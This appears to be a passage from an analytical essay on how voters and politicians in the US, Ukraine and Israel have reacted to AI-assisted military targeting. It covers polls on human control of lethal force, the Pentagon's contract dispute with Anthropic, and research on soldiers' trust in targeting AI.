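Pressure from Congress and the press has affected staffing more clearly than the use of AI. Before the war, Hegseth reportedly overruled military leaders and cut the programs that protect civilians. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to an April U.S. Senate (2026) letter. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's main center for preventing civilian casualties went from 40 staff to nine and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. In April, the Pentagon appeared to retreat from the cuts when its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the wider program with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size, according to Defense One (2026).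 More staff could catch more mistakes, but the proposal would not by itself limit what Maven may recommend or how quickly officers may approve its recommendations.

The parties disagreed about Minab, largely over secrecy, staffing and blame. Democrats made most of the public demands for the report, while a Republican president denied responsibility. Kaine, for example, asked how analysts could report doubts about a target and who would then review it. Politicians can raise all of these issues without opposing AI-assisted targeting.

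Republicans lost the midterms on 3 November, and both Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed. The loss is weak evidence that voters punished anyone for delegating decisions to AI. Iran was still attacking American forces and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz, so voters had plenty of reasons to be unhappy even if they had never heard of Maven.

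### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Just before the war began, Americans argued more directly about delegating decisions to AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the company wanted the military to promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input. In late February, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow broader use or lose the contract.

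The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's permission for "all lawful purposes". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that the government rather than individual companies should have the final say over how the military uses technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its two conditions. By early March, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

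Someone could agree with the Pentagon that a contractor shouldn't set military policy and still want a law against autonomous weapons. But the government's own rules may have been loosening. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo apparently removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment. If so, a company's contract terms would have mattered more because there was one fewer official limit.

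### What the polls asked

A Morning Consult poll on 25 February, three days before the war, found that only 21% of respondents supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. It also found that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, according to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) by ITIF, the technology think tank that commissioned the poll.

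A week into the war, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults a similar question for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Rocco (2026) reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that 75% agreed decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" rather than being left entirely to AI. The wording differed from the earlier poll's, so the four-point difference is not evidence that the war made people more permissive.

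The answers are also compatible with what reportedly happened in Minab, because a human did make the final decision if an officer approved the school as a target on Maven's recommendation. Asking for "meaningful" judgment addresses the problem more directly, but respondents had to decide for themselves what the word meant.

In a third poll, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 1,541 registered voters read on 8–12 March that Anthropic limited military uses of its technology to prevent misuse, while Hegseth said AI companies had a duty to support national defense without conditions. Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. The table compares the parties' answers to this question with their answers in February.

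| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force (February) | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight (February) | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government disagrees (February) | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons (February) | 58% | 43% | 15 |
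| The US should develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons (February) | 16% | 35% | 19 |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth (March) | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Democrats and Republicans agreed on the principle of human control but took opposite sides in the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth, which was partly about that principle. Change Research writes that support for Anthropic held across party lines, but 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth, who rejected Anthropic's conditions. If the two samples are comparable, at least 43% of Republicans both backed Hegseth and were among the 81% who wanted a human to make the final decision (81 + 62 − 100 = 43).

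Party loyalty probably explains much of this, because the March question named a Republican official. In February, Republicans who knew about the dispute were almost evenly divided on penalizing the company, with 44% calling it necessary for national security and 39% calling it government overreach. Their views may have hardened as they heard more from their own side or after the war began. But February's question was about the penalty and March's was about whose position people shared, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it appears.

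Respondents may also have been judging who should decide rather than whether machines should kill. The description Change Research reports giving voters did not mention autonomous weapons. Some Trump voters commented that a company that takes a government contract must let the government use its product. When the survey asked about an unnamed company that objected to certain military uses, 42% said the company should have the right to decide, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology.

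The dispute was public, but in February 56% of Americans had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it. It also concerned what the military might do with Claude, so nobody could point to a decision that a machine had already made. The Pentagon's ban on using its model hurt Anthropic immediately. Hegseth's position was less popular overall, but most of his own party's voters supported it, so he had little electoral reason to back down.

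These polls came too early to measure any reaction to AI's role in Minab, because Bloomberg published its investigation months later. The nine-country survey from January was also too early, since it ended before the war. No question in the table required people to weigh human control against soldiers' lives.

### Ukraine

Ukrainians have more reason than almost anyone to have thought about this trade-off, but there appears to be no published survey on whether they would let drones choose whom to attack. The four-country experiment in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* did not include Ukrainians. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) does poll them about AI, but mainly about their own use of it. In March, 27% used it at least weekly and 63% did not use it at all, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *27% of Ukrainians regularly use AI, according to a KMIS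 poll*.

According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukraine's military wants AI to take soldiers out of direct combat while people continue to oversee decisions to attack. It seems to keep that oversight largely for practical reasons, so its restraint probably depends on how reliable the systems are. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee recalled a system that had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people involved concluded that they couldn't leave such decisions to a machine.

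Restraint on autonomous weapons may already have been abandoned in at least one attack. A report that became public only in 2026 describes a test in about mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck without human input. Small Wars Journal (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed and notes that political debate has lagged behind the technology. If the report is accurate, Ukrainians had no chance to object for about two years. No party leader appears to have campaigned against the decision or suffered politically for it.

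The silence may mean that Ukrainians don't know about autonomous attacks or don't mind them. Fear of criticizing the government is probably not the main reason. In a KIIS poll reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Around 90% of Ukrainians believe government should be criticized even during war*, only 8% opposed all criticism of the authorities in wartime.

The nearest evidence on restraint comes from KIIS polls about strikes on Russian territory. *Ukrainians believe Ukraine should hit facilities in Russia* (Balachuk, 2026) reports that 90% supported such strikes in both February 2023 and January 2026, but the share who wanted to hit only military targets fell from 38% to 10%. This implies that the share willing to hit other targets as well rose from about 52% to 80%. "Other targets" could mean oil refineries as well as homes, so the polls don't prove that most Ukrainians would accept deliberate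 attacks on civilians. The change suggests that a long war has made people less particular about what their forces attack, and they may also have become less particular about how a drone chooses its target.

### Israel

In Gaza, Israeli intelligence units used AI to rank people and buildings by how likely they were to be linked to militants, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*. The magazine stresses that these were not fully autonomous weapons. Press reports described systems called Lavender and the Gospel in detail, so Israelis had a better chance than Ukrainians to learn what their military had delegated to AI. Yet there appears to be no published survey of Israeli civilians' views on AI-assisted targeting.

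Researchers have studied soldiers instead. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when the AI did, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information closed this gap.

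This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines, but it may not describe what happened in Gaza. A commenter on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, quotes the paper's account of reports that officers approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wonders whether participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Officers who process hundreds of targets may also stop scrutinizing them, even if they distrusted the software at first.

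Israeli polls suggest that a politician would have gained little by objecting to how the military selected targets. In July 2025, 78% of Jewish Israelis believed that the military was making substantial efforts to avoid unnecessary suffering in Gaza, and 70% trusted its reports on Palestinian civilian casualties, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). People who held these views had little reason to ask about targeting. By contrast, two-thirds of Arab Israelis thought that Israel could reduce the suffering but chose not to.

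Others may not regard the victims as civilians who deserve protection. i24NEWS reports a survey in which 62% of Israelis, and 76% of Israeli Jews, agreed that "there are no innocent people in Gaza". Arab Center Washington DC's *The Israeli Public Supports Wars, but Is Dissatisfied with the Results* (2026), a position paper strongly critical of Israel, finds that government and opposition supporters both approve of the wars and differ mainly in how much. None of these surveys mentions AI, but they help explain why the targeting systems don't seem to have become an issue between the parties or reduced support for any leader.

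AI can also weaken restraint without anyone deciding to abandon it. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that armies have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or attack them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 targets a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A government could then attack far more targets without changing its rules, and voters would have no new policy to object to. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and says it is unclear whether armies fighting in cities would cause much less destruction without these systems.
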